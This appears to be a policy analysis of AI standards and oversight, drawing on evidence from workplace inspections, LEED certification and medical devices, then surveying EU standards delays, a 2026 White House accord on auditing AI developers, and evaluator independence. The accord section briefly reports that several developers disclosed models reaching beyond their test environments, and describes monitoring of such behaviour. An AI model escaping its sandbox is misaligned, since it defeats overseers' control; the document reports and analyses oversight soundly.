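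Neither trial compared inspection with advice, so they do not show that inspection works better. An inspector who points out an unguarded machine gives advice as well as threatening a fine, and some of the benefit may come from the advice. OSHA could measure the effect of advice alone by offering its free consultations through a lottery whenever more businesses applied than it could serve. The proposed AI Compliance Assistance Office could do the same from its first year.

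The inspection studies also give a reason not to judge a standard, or the proposed AI testbeds, by compliance alone. Johnson's draft cites earlier research in which an OSHA inspection led to 28% to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace. Injuries fell by only 4% to 9%. These figures come from different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many violations have little to do with injuries.

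### Certifying green buildings

Narayanan and colleagues cite research that found LEED buildings had 50% lower emissions from water use, 48% lower from solid waste and 5% lower from transport than conventional buildings. Each figure covers only one part of a building's footprint, so the reduction in total emissions can be much smaller. If water accounted for 2% of a building's total emissions, waste for 3% and transport for 30%, the three savings together would reduce the total by only about 4%.

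They also leave out the energy that a building uses for heating, cooling and lighting. In *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?*, Clay, Severnini and Sun (2021) matched 60 federally owned buildings that gained LEED certification after a retrofit with similar uncertified federal buildings, then compared how energy use changed in each group. Comparing changes removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups, such as LEED buildings being larger.

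On average, certification reduced energy use by 3%, with a margin of error from a 12% saving to a 6% increase. The study doesn't rule out a useful saving but gives little reason to expect one. It covers only federal retrofits, not new or private buildings, though Clay and colleagues cite an analysis of commercial buildings in Phoenix that also found no effect.

The US Green Building Council has claimed far more, putting the energy savings from LEED buildings at $1.2 billion between 2015 and 2018. Clay and colleagues point out that the council compared the buildings with guidelines instead of measuring how they performed.

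The way LEED awards its certificate partly explains this. A building earns points in several categories, and energy accounts for a little over 30% of the points. An owner with a limited budget can therefore earn points on water or bicycle parking and spend less on insulation. Clay and colleagues found evidence of this trade-off, as buildings with higher water scores tended to save less energy. Energy use may also have changed after the period that counted for certification. Federal buildings without LEED certification were also becoming more efficient, which reduced the difference LEED could make.

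The energy score was more informative about energy use than the certificate. Buildings that scored one standard deviation higher on energy used 12.6% less energy after certification. This may partly reflect owners who already cared more about energy, but it suggests that the energy points captured real differences in energy use that the overall certificate did not show.

Narayanan and colleagues argue for regular revision, citing a 2019 study by Fiona Greer and others as evidence that LEED's link to environmental outcomes may be weaker than people had thought. Revision would not fix the problem that Clay and colleagues found unless it changed how the points add up. An AI certificate that combined scores for documentation, privacy and resistance to attack would have the same weakness, because a developer could offset poor security with excellent documentation. Requiring a minimum score in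 each category would help, as would publishing the separate scores for buyers to see.

### Medical devices, banks and cybersecurity

None of these studies tests the lessons from medical devices, banking indicators or cybersecurity, and each would need a different kind of evidence.

To study predicate creep, researchers could compare the recall rates of devices whose predicates had been recalled with those of devices whose predicates had not. They would have to compare devices of the same kind, because makers recall some kinds more often than others whatever the predicate. They would also need to allow for how closely each maker monitors its products, since a careless company might have few recalls because it doesn't notice faults. The same difficulty would arise with medical devices that use AI.

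Scoring banks risks changing their reported figures more than their behaviour. If a regulator scored a bank on its position on a single day, the bank could shrink its business just before that day and expand again afterwards. Comparing the bank's figures on the reporting date with those from the weeks on either side would expose this. Operators of critical infrastructure could also game the indicators that Narayanan and colleagues propose, for instance by naming an untested substitute for an AI supplier.

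Outcomes are harder to measure in cybersecurity because a company that adopts a good standard may detect more intrusions, so its incident count could rise even as its defences improve. Studies could reduce this problem by counting only incidents that outsiders would notice anyway, such as a hospital cancelling appointments after an attack, but companies that adopt standards may still have been more careful to begin with.

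The studies strengthen the case for publicity, but only where an authority has checked the facts and someone can penalize the party named. They support matching scrutiny to risk and weaken the case for broad private certificates like LEED. The value of advice remains untested, although "Repurposing the Wheel" devotes a recommendation to it and none to inspection.

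## How AI standards have developed since the report

By December 2026, most of the eleven recommendations in "Repurposing the Wheel" had some counterpart, but it was usually weaker than the report proposed or came from a different body. The report did not necessarily cause these developments, and some were already under way when it came out.

| Recommendation | Nearest later development | Status |
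|---|---|---|
| 1. Track AI dependencies in critical infrastructure | Voluntary federal guidance, November 2024 | Unclear whether operators track them |
| 2. Make agencies assess dependencies | White House guidance of March 2024, replaced in April 2025 | In another form |
| 3. Match military testing to risk | Safeguards for high-impact national security uses, October 2024 | In another form; current status unclear |
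| 4. Retest systems as they change | Monitoring by federal agencies; FDA approval of changes in advance | In another form |
| 5. Compliance help for small firms | EU's AI Act Service Desk | In another form, in the EU |
| 6. Study accreditation of AI certifiers | ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers, July 2025 | In another form |
| 7. Whistleblower protection, incident reports, funds to buy standards | California law, September 2025 | First two in another form; funds unclear |
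| 8. A FATF for AI | Company reports under a G7 code, 2025 | Loosely related |
| 9. NIST portal for technical news | NIST's early drafts of standards, 2025 | In another form |
| 10. Standards summits twice a year | International summit in Seoul, December 2025 | Partly done |
| 11. NIST testbeds for standards | NIST evaluation platform, July 2026 | In another form |

California's law bars large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic risks, and it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. The office's public summaries will be anonymous, but the office knows which company each report concerns, so it could compare companies' records. In this respect the law improves on Recommendation 7, whose untraceable reports would not allow such comparisons.

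In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, began publishing companies' own accounts of how they follow a voluntary G7 code for advanced AI. These reports are the nearest thing to an AI blacklist, but they do not name companies that break the code. Publicity has changed behaviour elsewhere when an authority checked the facts and someone could penalise the party named. The G7 reports involve no such checks or penalties.

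The European Commission's *AI Act* describes two forms of support for small firms, a Service Desk that answers questions about the EU's AI law and a voluntary AI Pact for companies willing to follow the law's main obligations early. The American office proposed in Recommendation 5, by contrast, would have had no federal AI law to explain.

President Biden's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* came with a framework that required extra safeguards for high-impact uses of AI in the armed forces. The framework sorted systems by what they would do rather than by what they cost, which is close to the aim of Recommendation 3.

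The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for federal agencies and researchers to meet at least twice a year to discuss how to evaluate AI. The summits in Recommendation 10 would be just as frequent, but they would bring standards bodies together to align their rules. The plan also called for investment in testbeds through the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

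### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. The Act states what developers must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. A developer that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* explains that the developer still has to comply with the law, but doesn't have to justify its own methods in detail.

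The process starts when the Commission sends a request to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. National delegations then draft the text in a joint committee, and an annex links each requirement to a provision of the law. Consultants appointed by the Commission check those links, and national standards bodies comment and vote. The presumption applies only once the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

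According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. In May 2026 the EU amended the Act, partly because the standards were missing. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

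The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. It covers quality management, such as who must check a system before release and how staff handle complaints. A hospital cannot use it to judge whether a model that reads X-rays misses too many tumours. The other standards were still in development, so developers would have to find their own way to show that they met the requirements those standards will cover.

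It makes sense that a process standard came first. A test is useful in a standard only if independent laboratories get similar results, but the same AI model can give different answers to the same question. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* adds that a general standard cannot set one acceptable error rate, because an error that hardly matters in content moderation could be dangerous in a diagnosis. A speaker in dig.watch's *Setting the Rules*, a summary of a session on global AI standards, said that process standards are relatively future-proof, whereas specific evaluations need updating as models advance.

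In October 2026, the Commission proposed cutting the average time for setting a European standard from six years to four. Four years from the May 2023 request would be May 2027, two years after the original deadline and only seven months before the postponed hiring rules apply. EN 18286 took seven months less than four years. The original deadline had allowed only 23 months, so much of the delay came from an unrealistic timetable.

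How quickly a standard is written seems to depend more on how many parties must agree and what the standard will be used for than on whether a private body writes it. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so the delay does not fit the idea that private standards are quick to write. The European committee needs national delegations to agree on a text precise enough to support a legal presumption, while LEED's owner can revise its standard without a government request.

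Under Europe's arrangement, a late standard can delay the law as well, so a company that dislikes the rules would have a reason to let the drafting drag on. The technical problems are enough to explain this delay, but the incentive will remain for later standards.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them, according to the European Parliament briefing. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in about ten months, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The code did not need a vote by national standards bodies, but following it gives a company no presumption of conformity.

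### The White House accord and its auditors

In the United States, the largest AI developers have promised outside checks without a law requiring them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the two-page text creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

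The accord has four layers. Each company monitors what its models can do during training and use, including whether they help with cyberattacks or enter computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. The concern about computer systems had precedent, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments.

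The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

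Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring an auditor also falls, awkwardly, a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will presumably check. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as calling these "minimum internal standards for internal controls". If each company writes its own, six favourable audits could be based on six different sets of standards.

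The accord also does not define who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not explain what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. It could also agree to leave the biggest risks out of the audit, and customers might mistake the narrow result for a general endorsement. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules could bring it business, but the accord does leave these questions open.

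Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Narayanan and colleagues expected accreditation to solve this problem.

International standards bodies have created part of what the accord lacks. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. An organisation can hire a certifier to check that it meets these requirements. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including the expertise their auditors need. National accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers are competent. This achieves much of the aim of Recommendation 6, although the recommendation proposed only a study.

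The accord could borrow this system of checks, but someone would also have to test the models themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard, so a developer could follow sound procedures for assessing and managing the risk that its model breaks into other computers, hold a valid certificate, and still release a model that does so.

Auditors and technical evaluators therefore need each other. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines an established audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This looks more useful than either part alone, but it leaves open which tests to run. The NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, had already raised that question in *Role of Standards* (2024), where it found wide agreement that technical standards may be necessary to define the method for some kinds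 of audit. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Anthropic offers the most detailed example of how a signatory might choose its evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. This access addresses a weakness of outside testing, which is that an evaluator who sees only the finished model may miss problems in how the developer trained it. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in advanced models and no shares in the company they evaluate.

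Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority METR has over it. This seems more serious than the social ties, which rules on conflicts of interest could deal with, because a bank cannot send its supervisor away after a critical report. METR's freedom to publish gives it some influence, as long as it keeps its access.

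Choosing evaluators with fewer ties to the industry would still leave some disputes about trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of these evaluators for close links to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Published criteria for independence would at least let critics of industry ties and critics of effective altruism ties judge every evaluator by the same rules.

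### Testing systems again after they change

Federal policy on testing has changed direction since 2023. The executive order that the report was meant to support required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In March 2024, the White House budget office, OMB, issued guidance under the order. Agencies had to review any AI that affected safety or rights, at least once a year and after significant changes. This was nearly the same as Recommendation 4, but the report should not be credited with the requirement, because OMB had already proposed it in a draft that the report cites.

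After President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, OMB replaced the guidance in April. The new version still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes an order of 2 June 2026 that revived government review of certain advanced models before release, as a voluntary arrangement for developers. NIST slides from March had already listed voluntary agreements that give the government early access to developers' models for national security tests, including tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons.

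NIST has also worked on the tools that such reviews need. In 2025 it began a pilot project to write early drafts of AI standards ("zero drafts") with public input and pass them to standards bodies to develop. This resembles the part of Recommendation 9 in which NIST would try out wording for later use. NIST followed with an evaluation platform in July 2026 and draft guidance in November. Shared tools can make companies' results easier to compare, but they do not require anyone to retest a model after changing it.

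The FDA has a more complete answer for medical devices. It can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device, in which the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will test each one and what could go wrong. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, almost a year before the report came out, and the FDA issued final guidance on using them for AI in December 2024.

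The manufacturer of the model in the earlier example, which misreads 1% of X-rays, might plan to retrain it every six months on images from new scanners. The plan could require the manufacturer to test each version on the same set of X-rays and release only those with an error rate of 1.1% or less. The error rate then couldn't rise to 2.6% over ten updates, as it could when each version only had to be close to the last.

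The rules also limit predicate creep between products. When a manufacturer compares a new device with one that has a change plan, it must use the version the FDA authorised before any of the planned changes. Otherwise, a competitor could compare its device with one that had already changed, and end up even further from the original version.

Change plans work less well for general-purpose models. The manufacturer of an X-ray reader knows what the device is for and can usually name the changes it will make, but a chatbot's developer may not know what the next version will be able to do, and so cannot list the risks in advance. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* suggests a more flexible approach, in which developers would monitor some properties continuously, test others at regular intervals, and write a rule in advance for which changes require a full reassessment. One rule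 for a chatbot might be to repeat the tests for dangerous abilities whenever it gets a new tool, such as control of a web browser.

### Who should write the standards

Mueller and Yoo want private bodies to write AI standards, provided they use open processes in which many kinds of participants reach agreement. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, adds that many companies now share the work of building one AI product. One supplies the data, another trains the general model, and a third adapts it. Those companies know best what they need to tell each other, which is a good reason to involve them in writing the standards.

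But the people whom AI systems affect are not in that chain. If hiring software wrongly rejects someone, that person has no obvious seat on a technical committee, and few people can spend years in its meetings. A private standard that also has legal force needs more public scrutiny than one that companies follow voluntarily.

On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, announced that she had asked the Commission for more transparency about how AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An earlier court case concerned access to finished standards. In March 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in a dispute over toy safety standards that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. People can read a finished standard to learn what the law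 expects, but it doesn't show who asked for a weaker requirement while it was being drafted.

More transparency could further delay a process that is already late, particularly if committees have to answer every objection. Publishing drafts, members' employers and the reasons for major changes would take less time and still let outsiders notice when one industry dominated. It would also fit Mueller and Yoo's case for private standards, which relies on the process being open.

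American developers are considering a body with more authority than a standards committee. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea. His model was similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. A government agency oversees that authority, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it. Without government oversight and compulsory membership, an AI version would depend on the companies it tested continuing to take part voluntarily.

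*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the digital rights group CDT, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. The accord's internal standards carry that risk because a company could pass an audit against rules that nobody outside had seen. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set shared standards and best practices. If they publish the results and let outsiders comment, the accord could become the kind of open private standard-setting that Mueller and Yoo defend.
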